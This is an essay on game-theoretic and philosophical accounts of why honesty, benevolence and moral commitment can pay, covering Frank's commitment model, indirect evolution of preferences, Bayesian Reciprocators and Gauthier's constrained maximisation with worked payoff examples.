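In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), the economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions solve the commitment problem. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but where people need trust, Frank saw "great advantage in being known to be a blusher". In his book *Passions within Reason* (1988), he extended the argument to other feelings, such as sympathy, love and rage. He compared pursuing self-interest to trying to be spontaneous, since in many situations people who consciously aim at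 their own advantage fail to get it.

Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, developed a parallel idea in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). In *The Affections and the Passions* (1993), he distinguished affections, which are lasting goodwill or ill will towards particular people, from passions, which are responses to what someone has just done, such as gratitude or anger. He argued that either kind of emotion can get a selfish person to cooperate.

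One person's affection can give a selfish person a reason to help. Suppose Ann is so fond of Ben that she splits everything they have equally at the end of each year. Ben cares only about himself, but if he can give up 1 to bring Ann 5, he will, because their total rises by 4 and his half rises by 2. This works only if Ann shares after Ben has acted. Hirshleifer uses King Lear as an example of benevolence that fails to win cooperation. Lear divides his kingdom between his two elder daughters at the start of the play, so he has nothing left to offer them.

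Hirshleifer added that emotional people can survive in competition with selfish calculators only if their emotions bring them material gains as well as good feelings. Any version of the argument has to meet this condition. Satisfaction alone doesn't help a benevolent person feed their children, so it can't count as evidence that benevolence evolves.

Anger can meet this condition too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A calculating responder would accept 1 out of 10, since 1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more. But if the proposer knows that the responder would angrily refuse anything below 5, the responder gets 5.

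*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes a test of this idea with one dollar at stake. An actress played the responder and sent the proposer a demand, with a short video of her face. When she demanded 70 per cent, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded half, her expression made no difference, seemingly because that demand was already believable and only the less plausible threat needed anger to support it.

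The responder's temper gets her a larger share of the same total, but if the proposer misjudges it, both get nothing. Akdeniz and van Veelen stress that commitment can evolve even when it hurts the common good, and that vengefulness is one likely result. The commitment argument therefore supports honesty in deals that need trust, but also a reputation for rage in disputes over shares.

Frank also argued that guilt can benefit people even if nobody else sees it. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains that people give too much weight to the present, and guilt gives them an immediate reason not to cheat. Suppose someone with a reputation worth 20 could gain 1 by cheating, with a one-in-ten chance of losing that reputation. His expected loss is 2, so he should refrain. But if he counts future losses at a third of their size, the loss seems to be only 0.67, and he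 cheats. Guilt equivalent to a further loss of 0.5 would stop him. A patient person who judges the odds well doesn't need this help, and Collins objects that Frank gives too little credit to people who behave well simply because they expect others to find out.

### Frank's model of honest and dishonest types

Frank asked whether honest people could survive if material payoffs alone decided which type multiplied. In his model, honest people never cheat a partner and dishonest people always do. The table illustrates this with the payoffs from the example of Ann and Ben, except that both partners can now cheat. Each entry is the payoff of the person named on the left.

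| | Honest partner | Dishonest partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 4 | 0 |
| **Dishonest** | 6 | 2 |

Anyone can also work alone and earn 2. If everyone can see who is honest, honest people deal only with each other and earn 4, while dishonest people have to deal with each other or work alone, and earn 2. Honest people then multiply until the dishonest disappear.

If nobody can tell honest people from dishonest ones, the result reverses. Let h be the honest share of the population. An honest person who enters a partnership at random earns 4h on average, and a dishonest one earns 6h + 2(1 − h), which is 4h + 2. The dishonest always earn 2 more, so their share grows. Once they make up half the population, an honest person expects only 2 from a partnership, the same as from working alone. Honest people then stop entering partnerships, and everyone earns 2.

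Frank's more realistic case lies between these two. Suppose anyone can find out a partner's type, but doing so reduces their payoff by 1, perhaps because of the time spent asking around. An honest person who checks, and then deals only with other honest people, earns 4 − 1 = 3. One who doesn't check earns 4h, where h is the share of people who are honest. Checking is therefore worthwhile when 4h is less than 3, which means when fewer than 75 per cent of people are honest.

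When fewer than 75 per cent of people are honest, honest people check their partners and earn 3, while dishonest people can't cheat anyone and earn 2, so honesty spreads. Above 75 per cent, honest people stop checking and dishonest people earn 2 more than they do, so dishonesty spreads. The population therefore settles at 75 per cent, where honest people do equally well whether or not they check. If a third of honest people don't check, a dishonest person meets a trusting victim in a quarter of his encounters and earns 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3, the same as everyone else.

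This equality limits how far the model supports the instrumental case. Honest people earn more than dishonest people only while they are scarcer than they will be once the population settles. After that, everyone earns 3, which is better than the 2 they would earn in a society without honest people, but no one gains by being honest instead of dishonest. The model therefore explains why both honest and dishonest people survive.

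The share of honest people also depends heavily on the cost of checking someone's character. The population settles at 90 per cent honest if a check costs 0.4, and at 60 per cent if it costs 1.6. Above 2, an honest person does better working alone than paying for a check. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short summary of Frank's theory, gives the general rule that the more it costs to judge character, the more defectors a society will have.

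### When honesty shows only roughly

The 75 per cent figure assumes that a check never fails. In Frank's 1987 model, people see only rough signs of each other's honesty, such as tone of voice or facial expression. In 鵜野's numerical version of the model, observers rate each person's signal from 0 to 5. Honest people average 3 and range from 1 to 5, while dishonest people average 2 and range from 0 to 4. Anyone above 4 must be honest and anyone below 1 must be dishonest, but most people fall in between.

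The chance that someone with a given signal is honest depends on how common honesty is in the population. If 30 per cent of people are honest, someone with a signal of 3 has a 44 per cent chance of being honest. If 70 per cent are honest, the chance rises to 81 per cent. The payoffs in this version are 4 for cheating an honest partner, 3 for mutual honesty, 2 for mutual cheating or working separately, and 1 for an honest person who is cheated. With these payoffs, an honest person should accept a partner who is at least 50 per cent likely to be honest, so he would reject someone with a signal of 3 in the first population and accept them in the second.

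Everyone wants a partner with a strong signal, so people end up with partners whose signals resemble their own. When honest people are very rare, only those with signals above 4 can trust each other. About 14 per cent of honest people have such signals and earn 3, while the rest earn 2, for an average of 2.14. Dishonest people earn 2, so honesty can spread even when almost no one is honest. Reciprocators in the donation game, by contrast, had to reach a certain share of the population before they did better than defectors.

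When nearly everyone is honest, people trust all but the most suspicious faces. About 86 per cent of dishonest people then pass as honest and earn 4. Dishonest people therefore average 3.7, compared with 3 for honest people. Each type does better when it is rare, so both persist in the population.

鵜野 then adds a cost of 0.25 for reading signals. The population settles with between 50 and 60 per cent of people honest, although reading signals would remain worthwhile until the figure reached 87.5 per cent, because some dishonest people look honest enough to pass. The simpler model, in which the population settled exactly where checking stopped being worthwhile, now looks optimistic. The argument is weaker the more easily people can fake the signs of honesty, and Collins suspects that faking them is easier than Frank believed.

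### How much concern for others survives

Frank's honest types may be honest because they fear guilt, without caring about their partners. Economists study benevolence itself by treating it as the weight a person gives to someone else's payoff and asking which weights survive. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the method in 1992. Players choose whatever best satisfies their own motives, but only their material payoffs determine which motives spread.

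Helmut Bester and Güth applied it to altruism in 1998, using a game of this kind. Ann puts effort x into her work and Ben puts in y. Ann's material payoff is x(1 + ky − x) and Ben's is y(1 + kx − y). If k is positive, each person's effort makes the other's more productive, as when two people run a workshop together. If k is negative, each person's effort makes the other's less productive, as when two people fish the same small lake.

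Suppose Ann maximises her own payoff plus a times Ben's. Setting the derivative to zero gives her best effort:

x = [1 + k(1 + a)y] / 2

When k is positive, Ann works harder if she cares about Ben, because her effort helps him. If Ben can see that she cares, he expects her to work harder. This makes his own effort more rewarding, so he works harder too, which benefits Ann. The table shows the results for k = 1/2, with a weight of either zero or one third.

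| Ann's weight on Ben | Ben's weight on Ann | Ann's effort | Ben's effort | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.446 | 0.465 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

In the second row, Ann is the only benevolent person in a selfish population. She earns less than Ben but slightly more than selfish people earn with each other. In a large population, this second difference is what makes benevolence spread. Once benevolence is common, a selfish newcomer earns more than each partner he meets, but his 0.465 is less than the 0.469 that benevolent people earn with one another.

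The stable weight balances a cost against a gain. If Ann works a little harder than would be best for her alone, each extra unit of effort costs her aky. Ben responds by raising his effort by k(1 + a)/2 units, and each of those is worth kx to her. When both have the same weight, x equals y, and the cost and the gain are equal if

a = k(1 + a)/2, which gives a = k/(2 − k).

For k = 1/2, this is one third. Everyone would earn 0.5 if they all cared about others as much as themselves, but such a population would not be stable, because someone who cared a little less would earn more.

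The same formula gives a negative weight when k is negative. For k = −1/2 the weight is −0.2, meaning that Ann would accept a loss of up to 0.2 to make Ben lose 1. If Ben can see her spite, he expects her to fish aggressively and holds back, which leaves more for her. Spite therefore spreads, and everybody ends up with 0.156 instead of the 0.160 that selfish people would each earn. So making motives visible favours good motives only where people gain from each other's efforts.

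If k is zero, the stable weight is zero. In the donation game k is zero, because Ben's cost of giving is the same whatever Ann does. A selfish Ben keeps his money whether or not Ann cares about him, so unconditional benevolence earns her nothing even when he can see it. To benefit, she would have to care about some people and not others.

In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya published a more general theory that allows any preferences, including ones that depend on the partner's type. They found that when players can see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient. The game with k = −1/2 illustrates why. A newcomer could treat spiteful people exactly as they treat each other, but give full weight to the payoffs of his own kind. He would earn 0.156 with them and 0.167 with his own kind, so he would do better overall than they do. The spiteful population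 looked stable only because the earlier calculation assumed that each person gives the same weight to everyone else's payoff.

### Motives that nobody can see

If motives are hidden, Ben can't respond to Ann's benevolence, so it only lowers her own payoff. Suppose k is 1/2 again and everyone gives others a weight of one third. They all choose an effort of 0.75 and earn 0.469. A selfish newcomer whom nobody recognises as selfish chooses an effort of 0.688 and earns 0.473, so selfishness spreads until the weight reaches zero. Benevolence can't then return, because a hidden benevolent person in a selfish population earns 0.441 while the others earn 0.444.

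The general theory gives a similar result. When preferences are completely hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that some inefficient equilibria stop being stable if there is even a small chance of seeing a partner's preferences. This could happen in the stag hunt. If everyone hunts hare, people who hunt stag only when they recognise each other gain when they do so and otherwise lose nothing.

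Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) found a way for moral motives to evolve unseen. They supposed that people are more likely to meet others of their own type than chance would predict, perhaps because children learn their values from their parents and then deal mostly with neighbours. Let r be the extra chance of meeting one's own type. In a population of cooperators playing the donation game, a rare defector meets another defector with probability r and earns (1 − r)b, while cooperators earn b − c. Cooperators do better if

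b − c > (1 − r)b, which simplifies to r > c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, r must exceed one fifth, the same threshold that applied to the chance of another round and to the chance of a donor knowing the record. If r is 0.3, the defector earns 3.5 and each cooperator earns 4, even though nobody can recognise anyone.

The motive that Alger and Weibull found to be stable is close to benevolence but not the same. A person who has it, whom they called *Homo moralis*, maximises a weighted mix of the payoff he actually expects and the payoff he would get if his partner acted as he does. The second payoff resembles Kant's test of asking whether everyone could act on the same principle. When r is 0.3, the stable weight on the second payoff is also 0.3. Giving lowers both payoffs by 1, but it also adds 5 to the second, because there his partner gives too. Its total value to him is 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5, so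 he gives.

Benevolent and Kantian people can behave differently. In the stag hunt, suppose Ann is sure that Ben will hunt hare. If she hunts the stag, she gets nothing and Ben gets no more than he would have anyway, so a benevolent Ann hunts hare too. A Kantian Ann who puts a weight of 0.8 on what she would get if Ben acted as she does values the stag at 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and a hare at 3, so she hunts the stag and gets nothing.

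Interacting mostly with one's own type does not always help altruism evolve, because neighbours may also compete with each other. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe a cancellation effect in the evolution of altruism among relatives. If Ann helps a neighbour of her type and the neighbour then has more children, those children may crowd out the children of other neighbours, who are also likely to share her type. If competition is as local as helping, the effects cancel and altruism doesn't evolve, however large the benefit. Moral motives that others can't see can therefore evolve only if people cooperate with their own type more than they compete with it.

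### Working out motives from conduct

People may be able to infer someone's hidden motives from their actions. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated agents that do this, called Bayesian Reciprocators. Each agent values its own payoff plus its partner's payoff weighted by the probability that the partner has the same values. If giving costs the agent c = 1 and benefits the partner b = 5, the agent gives whenever it assigns that probability a value above one in five. The threshold is again c/b, but here it applies to the agent's belief about its partner.

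Reciprocators start by assuming a 50 per cent chance that a new partner shares their values. If the only other types are selfish agents and unconditional altruists, they give each a 25 per cent chance. Suppose people do the opposite of what they intend 5 per cent of the time. If Ann gives to Ben, his estimate that she is a reciprocator rises to 66 per cent. If she refuses, it falls to 9 per cent and he stops giving to her. Further gifts can't raise the estimate above two thirds, because an altruist would have made them too. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where reciprocators quickly identified selfish partners but had more trouble telling one another from altruists.

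The agents also take account of why someone might have refused. If Ben has just refused Ann and she then refuses him, he considers that she may be a reciprocator who now doubts him. This handles the justified refusals that caused trouble for image scoring, without a separate rule for each situation. It also lets the agents deal with new situations, including some simulations in which no two interactions had the same payoffs. Cooperation emerged both when pairs met repeatedly and when strangers could watch one another. In evolutionary competition, the Bayesian Reciprocators beat established strategies such as tit for tat.

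The Bayesian Reciprocator model comes closer than Frank's to showing that real concern for others can benefit the agent who has it, because its agents value their partners' payoffs when they act. Their concern is narrow, though, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the agent a "parochial cooperator". A Bayesian Reciprocator that becomes sure its partner is an unconditional altruist stops valuing the partner's payoff and exploits the partner. The method also can't detect a knave who cheats only in secret.

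Inferring someone's disposition can even undermine cooperation if the observer cares only about their own payoff. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each player sees a few of a new partner's past actions, and a small minority follow fixed habits regardless of payoff. A clean record suggests that the partner will probably cooperate. In some versions of the game, players gain more by defecting against a cooperator than against another defector, so a partner's clean record gives them more reason to defect. They showed that universal defection is then the only stable outcome, no matter how many actions players see.

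When players gain more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator, cooperation can last if they see at least two of a partner's past actions. They cooperate with partners who have no recorded defections, sometimes defect against those with one, and defect against those with two or more. The donation game is on the border between this case and the opposite one, because defecting saves the same cost c whatever the partner does. Bayesian Reciprocators avoid a breakdown in cooperation because they value the payoff of a partner they believe to be like themselves, so they gain less by cheating one with a clean record.

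### Whether guilt changes the game

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, object that Frank's theory misuses game theory. They read him as relying on David Gauthier's idea of a constrained maximiser, an agent disposed to cooperate with those it expects to cooperate, even when it would gain more by defecting. They agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore that no consistent mathematics can describe games with such players. They argue that a player who prefers to cooperate with a cooperator is by definition not in a prisoner's dilemma, so guilt can't have led that player to cooperate in one.

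Ben feels guilty when he cheats an honest partner. When both partners can cheat, the material payoffs are 6 for cheating an honest partner, 4 for mutual honesty, 2 for mutual cheating and 0 for the victim. If guilt lowers the value Ben places on cheating an honest partner from 6 to 3, he prefers mutual honesty, and his best choice is to match what his partner does. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Ben should be honest only if he thinks his partner is more than two thirds likely to be honest too.

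Ross and Dumouchel accept that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games. In their view, emotions are social signals with culturally evolved meanings, and people use them to settle which game they are playing. Others can infer from an angry face or a warm greeting what kind of dealings to expect. If these meanings are conventional, however, people might learn to use the signals without having the feelings, and observers would then need some other reason to believe the signals.

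The objection is weaker against Frank's population model than against the idea that a calculating agent could simply decide to be trustworthy. Selection in Frank's model depends on material payoffs, which remain those of a prisoner's dilemma however guilty anyone feels. The honest types were never disposed to cheat, so they don't choose honesty against their own preferences. A calculating agent who decided to be trustworthy would still prefer the 6 from cheating to the 4 from cooperating once someone trusted him, unless the decision had changed what he wanted or was able to do.

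## Gauthier's argument that it is rational to become moral

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a self-interested person has good reason to change in this way. He started from the view, common in economics, that people act rationally when they do whatever best satisfies their own preferences. He also assumed that people take no interest in each other's welfare, because he wanted morality to bind even those who don't care about others.

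Gauthier's argument has four steps. People can choose what sort of person to be, as well as what to do. Those disposed to keep agreements get chances to cooperate that others are refused. This holds even though people can only partly see each other's dispositions. Finally, if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

### Straightforward and constrained maximisers

Suppose Ann and Ben have agreed to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. In one of Gauthier's examples, exploiting a partner is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3 to each, mutual defection 1/3, and being exploited 0.

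A straightforward maximiser does whatever she expects to benefit her most at the time, so she breaks the agreement. A constrained maximiser keeps it if she expects to do better by cooperating than she would if nobody cooperated. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, reduces Gauthier's longer definition to this comparison. If Ann is constrained and sure of Ben, she compares the 2/3 from cooperating with the 1/3 from mutual defection, and ignores the 1 she could get by cheating him. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability x, cooperating is worth 2x/3 to her. She therefore cooperates only if x is more than one half, so she is not easy to exploit.

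Constrained maximisation differs from protecting one's reputation. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes that straightforward and constrained maximisers might both play tit for tat in a repeated game. In a round that both players know is the last, a straightforward maximiser defects, while a constrained one cooperates if she expects her partner to be constrained too.

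Gauthier's constrained maximiser also insists on terms that are roughly fair. He measured a person's concession as the share of their greatest possible gain that they give up, and proposed making the largest concession as small as possible. Suppose a deal could bring Ann at most 8 and Ben at most 4, and every 2 that Ann gives up brings Ben 1. Each then concedes half, so Ann gains 4 and Ben gains 2. Neither may improve their starting position beforehand by making the other worse off. Because these terms are for people who can benefit each other, they provide little for anyone with nothing to offer.

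### If everyone could see everyone's disposition

Gauthier first imagined people whose dispositions are transparent. A constrained maximiser cooperates with others of her kind and defects against everyone else, so if a share r of the population is constrained, she earns 2/3 with probability r and 1/3 otherwise. Nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximiser, who always earns 1/3. If only one person in ten is constrained, constrained maximisers earn about 0.37 on average and straightforward maximisers earn 0.33. McClennen points out that the constrained maximiser gains from the opportunities her disposition brings her, not from the choices she makes once she has them.

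An opposing argument treats Ben's behaviour as fixed. Being straightforward then seems the better choice, for the same reason that defecting does in a single prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier rejected this argument, and Sobel (1993) examines the dispute in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) explains that the opposing argument takes the chance that others will cooperate as given, while Gauthier's makes it depend on the agent's own disposition. Gauthier's argument is the right one if Ben can see what Ann is like before he acts.

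Even then, two constrained maximisers might fail to cooperate. Mintoff observes that Ann will cooperate only if she expects Ben to, and Ben only if he expects Ann to, so each may wait for the other. They could instead cooperate with anyone they see to be a constrained maximiser, but that makes the definition of a constrained maximiser circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested that they look for another property, such as being ready to return cooperation when moving second. A straightforward maximiser lacks that property, because by the time she moves she has nothing to gain by cooperating. The same puzzle arises for computer programs that read each other's code.

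### Translucency and the p/q condition

Gauthier called real people translucent rather than transparent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. A constrained person will therefore sometimes miss a chance to cooperate and sometimes trust a cheat.

Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser is exploited when she meets a straightforward one. In every other encounter both defect. Write u'' for the payoff from mutual cooperation and u' for the payoff from mutual defection, with 1 for exploiting and 0 for being exploited. The average payoffs are:

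Constrained: u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

Straightforward: u' + rq(1 − u')

Everyone starts from u'. The constrained person gains u'' − u' whenever she meets and recognises one of her own kind, and loses u' whenever a cheat takes her in. The straightforward person gains 1 − u' whenever he takes someone in. The constrained disposition pays better if

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u' / [r(u'' − u')].

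With Gauthier's payoffs, the right-hand side simplifies to (1 + r)/r. If half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q. If p is 80 per cent and q is 20 per cent, constrained people earn 0.433 on average and straightforward ones earn 0.400. If q rises to 30 per cent, constrained people earn 0.417 and straightforward ones earn 0.433.

The required ratio depends heavily on the payoffs. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, a cooperator gives up 1 so that the other player gains 5. On Gauthier's scale, where the best payoff is 1 and the worst is 0, this game has u'' = 5/6 and u' = 1/6, and the ratio is much lower.

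| Share of people who are constrained | Ratio p/q needed, Gauthier's payoffs | Ratio p/q needed, donation game |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 5 | 2 |
| 10% | 11 | 3.5 |

The required ratio is always above 1, so constraint is never advantageous if people are only guessing at each other's dispositions. Experiments can test how accurately people judge them.

The formula leaves out the case where Ann recognises Ben as constrained but he wrongly doubts her. She then gets 0 and he gets 1, though neither is a cheat. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model and discusses what values p and q can take. With Gauthier's payoffs, the omission doesn't weaken his argument, because such a pair averages 1/2 each, more than the 1/3 each would get if both defected.

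*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* argues for a more demanding requirement, that everyone's skill at detection be common knowledge. This means that everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. Without this common knowledge, Ann might correctly judge Ben to be constrained and still defect, because she doubts that he can tell the same about her.

### When others are choosing too

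The condition shows when one person should become constrained, given how many others already are, but it is much less useful for a population that has yet to choose. With Gauthier's payoffs, p at 80 per cent and q at 20 per cent, the average payoffs for the two dispositions are as follows. Each entry is the payoff of the person named on the left.

| | Constrained partner | Straightforward partner |
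|---|---|---|
| **Constrained** | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| **Straightforward** | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Each disposition is best when enough other people have it, so the choice between them is a stag hunt. Becoming constrained is worthwhile only if more than a third of the population has already done so. In Frank's model, by contrast, honesty was most advantageous when it was rare, because honest people stopped checking their partners once cheats became scarce. Gauthier's p and q stay the same however many cheats there are.

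A constrained maximiser has some protection below the threshold. Suppose only one person in ten is constrained and she trusts everyone who seems constrained. In a hundred encounters she would cooperate successfully in 8 and be exploited in 18. She would do better by defecting in all of them, so under her own rule she stops cooperating. She then earns 1/3, the same as everyone else, and neither gains nor loses by being constrained.

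Mintoff makes a related objection, that Gauthier treats other people's choices inconsistently. When Ann decides whether to cooperate, Gauthier has her treat Ben as someone who is also deciding and whose choice may depend on hers. But when she chooses a disposition, Gauthier has her treat everyone else's disposition as fixed. Mintoff suggests Gauthier could reply that choosing a disposition is only a device for showing which one is best to have, but he thinks the inconsistency would then reappear when the dispositions are compared. Franssen similarly concludes that the argument may apply only to a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. A newcomer to a fairly honest society could then use the argument, but it wouldn't explain why rational people without such a society would create one.

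It is also unclear how anyone becomes constrained. People can't usually acquire a disposition by deciding to have it, and *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* criticises Gauthier for never specifying a mechanism. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, makes the same criticism and proposes that people become constrained through repeated dealings, which create conventions that reward cooperation and spread information about who can be trusted.

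If people learn about each other from past dealings, however, straightforward maximisers can also earn trust. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* describes one who cooperates with cooperators and defects only when this won't make others less willing to cooperate with him. He behaves well most of the time, but his disposition hasn't changed, and he cheats in last rounds and in secret. Gauthier's constrained maximiser does better than him only if others can see something about her that isn't in her record.

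### Cooperating only where one must

Gauthier compared only two dispositions, so a third may be better than both. The philosopher Peter Danielson proposed a rival that he called reciprocal cooperation. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with those who would otherwise defect against him. He therefore cooperates with constrained maximisers but exploits unconditional cooperators, whereas a constrained maximiser cooperates with both groups.

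Suppose dispositions are transparent, and 60 per cent of people are constrained maximisers, 20 per cent always cooperate and 20 per cent are straightforward maximisers. A constrained maximiser earns 2/3 from 80 per cent of people and 1/3 from the rest, an average of 0.60. A reciprocal cooperator earns the same from everyone except the unconditional cooperators, from whom he earns 1 instead of 2/3, so his average is 0.67.

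Gauthier can't reject this strategy simply because it is unfair to the innocent. He set out to justify fairness by its benefits, and here unfairness brings greater benefits. Constrained maximisers could refuse to deal with anyone who exploits the innocent, but they would lose 1/3 each time, so they would need a further reason to refuse. If nobody cooperates unconditionally, the two strategies do equally well. Danielson's objection therefore undermines Gauthier's case for sparing those who never retaliate, but not his case for cooperating with other wary people.

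### Seeming constrained

A person who only seems constrained can do better still. The values of p and q are averages, but someone deciding how to live should care about his own chances. When half the population is constrained, p is 80 per cent and q is 20 per cent, constrained people earn 0.433. A straightforward maximiser who can deceive 30 per cent of the constrained people he meets earns the same. If he can deceive 40 per cent, he earns 0.467, and if he passes as constrained as often as genuinely constrained people do, he earns 0.60.

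So Gauthier's advice depends on how well a person can deceive others. Someone whose face gives him away should become constrained, but a gifted liar, like Hume's sensible knave, should not. Gauthier could reply, as Hume did, that even a gifted liar may overrate his gift. But that is a reason for the liar to estimate his gift carefully, and a careful estimate may still favour lying.

Gauthier conceded that a purely self-interested person who owned the ring of Gyges would have no reason to behave fairly, as MacIntosh (1989) notes in *Two Gauthiers?*. His argument from translucency was not meant to cover people who can act unseen.

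### Can a rational disposition lead to irrational acts?

Gauthier also claimed that if Ann benefits from becoming constrained, it is rational for her to keep an agreement later, even when breaking it would be better for her. Derek Parfit disputed this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an example from Schelling. A robber threatens to hurt a man's family unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. While drugged, he begs the robber to go on hurting him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does while drugged is still irrational. In the same way, it could be rational for Ann to become someone who sometimes acts irrationally.

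Parfit's distinction also applies to beliefs. If people deal only with those who think it rational to keep agreements, Ann may benefit from believing Gauthier's theory. But she would benefit just as much if the theory were false, so the benefit isn't evidence that it is true.

Gauthier answers that practical rationality applies to dispositions first and to acts second. Campbell defends this order by arguing that a theory of rationality should support itself. A person who judges every act separately ends up with the straightforward disposition and so does worse by her own standard. MacIntosh replies that putting dispositions first only moves the problem, because the best disposition to have still leads to some acts that are not the best available. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, agrees with Gauthier that an act can be rational without maximising.

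MacIntosh mainly asks what happens to the disposition when the time comes to act. Suppose Ben moves first and has already cooperated. Ann became constrained because 2/3 is better than 1/3. Now that her disposition has secured Ben's cooperation, she can get 1 instead of 2/3 by defecting, so the reasoning that led her to adopt the disposition now favours dropping it. If she can drop it, Ben should have foreseen this and refused to deal with her. The disposition is therefore useful only if she can't, or won't, give it up.

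MacIntosh considers two ways this could be true. The disposition might be a mechanism, such as a deep habit or a compulsion planted by hypnosis, that makes Ann cooperate whatever she wants at the time. This would reassure Ben, but her cooperation would be neither voluntary nor rational by Gauthier's definition, which ties rational action to present preferences. Or Ann might change her preferences, so that she cares about cooperating with people who share this preference. If she values that cooperation at more than the 1/3 she could gain by cheating, she keeps the agreement because she wants to. Her act is then rational and voluntary, but she is no longer constraining herself, because she has become a straightforward maximiser with different preferences.

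MacIntosh thinks the second reading is better and fits most of what Gauthier wrote. It also makes Gauthier's view close to that of Frank, whose honest people feel guilt when they cheat. But Gauthier's people must acquire their feelings for a reason, while Frank's already have them. MacIntosh allows that some people may be unable to acquire them. For those people the argument supports a mechanism at best, and their cooperation will not be rational.

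McClennen tried to avoid both readings with what he called resolute choice. A resolute person makes a plan and carries it out because she resolved to, without needing a compulsion or a new taste for fairness. Before the agreement, Ann would most like to cheat while Ben trusts her. But if Ben can see what she is like, the best outcome she can get is mutual cooperation. A resolute Ann lets this settle what she prefers to do when her turn comes, even though she would still rank the outcome of cheating higher if she considered it by itself. McClennen therefore thinks it is misleading to call her constrained, because she never acts against what she prefers to do at the time.

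MacIntosh objects that this still doesn't explain why Ann should stick to her resolution if she still wants the outcome that cheating would bring. McClennen answers that people who can stick to their plans do better by their own standards than people who can't. That is a good reason to want to be resolute, but someone who agrees with Parfit will say that it is again a reason to have the disposition, not a reason to act on it.

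Binmore, whose criticism Ross and Dumouchel used against Frank, objected that Gauthier had changed the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither player's choice affects the other's. If Ben can see Ann's disposition and responds to it, she has in effect made an earlier move that he observed. McClennen illustrates how such a change can matter with a game in which each player announces a choice, either may revise their own after hearing the other's, and a referee carries out the choices once both are content. Nobody can defect on a cooperator in this game, because the cooperator would revise his choice. Both players should therefore cooperate, but an ordinary maximiser would do so too.

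Binmore's charge does little to weaken the claim that becoming constrained can benefit a person. That claim describes a two-stage game, in which people first acquire visible dispositions and then deal with each other, and the p/q condition holds whatever the game is called. The charge does much more to weaken the claim that cooperation is rational in the second stage considered alone. Someone with a strong conscience doesn't need this second claim, because she will keep her agreements anyway. It matters most to a person who relies on reasoning alone to keep her word. If she becomes convinced that keeping it is irrational, she will break it, and anyone who foresees this will not deal with her.

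### From maximising to Pareto-optimality

Gauthier eventually gave up trying to base cooperation on maximising. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he argued that rational people should work together to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome when their best replies to each other would not produce one. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. In *A Society of Individuals* (2016), his contribution to a symposium on his work in the journal *Dialogue*, he contrasts his defence of Pareto-optimisation with the orthodox defence of maximisation.

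The new theory removes the awkward step from dispositions to acts, so Ann no longer needs to show that keeping her agreement follows from a disposition that maximises her payoff. She and Ben would each get 1/3 by seeking their best reply and 2/3 by cooperating, and Gauthier now thought this was enough to make cooperation the rational choice. Paul Hurley writes in a review of Gauthier's collection *Rational Deliberation* that Gauthier came to regard the idea that individual acts are rational only if they maximise as a "dogma".

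Pareto-optimality alone doesn't select mutual cooperation, though. If Ann exploits Ben, she gets 1 and he gets 0, which is also Pareto-optimal because no other outcome would help him without hurting her. Gauthier ruled this outcome out by requiring that cooperation leave each person better off than best replies would, and that it divide the gains fairly. A defender of maximisation can ask why Ann should accept these requirements when she could have 1. Browne (2017), in *Reason and Pareto-Optimization*, describes Gauthier's view as being that rational action should sometimes aim at Pareto-optimality. The "sometimes" matters because a partner who is going to defect gives Ann no way to reach an outcome that is better for both.

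The change also weakens the link with self-interest. In 1986, Gauthier could argue that the Foole would do better by his own standard if he became constrained, whereas he later argues that the standard itself is wrong. If the Foole breaks a covenant and nobody finds out, he keeps the profit, even though he has deliberated badly on the later view.

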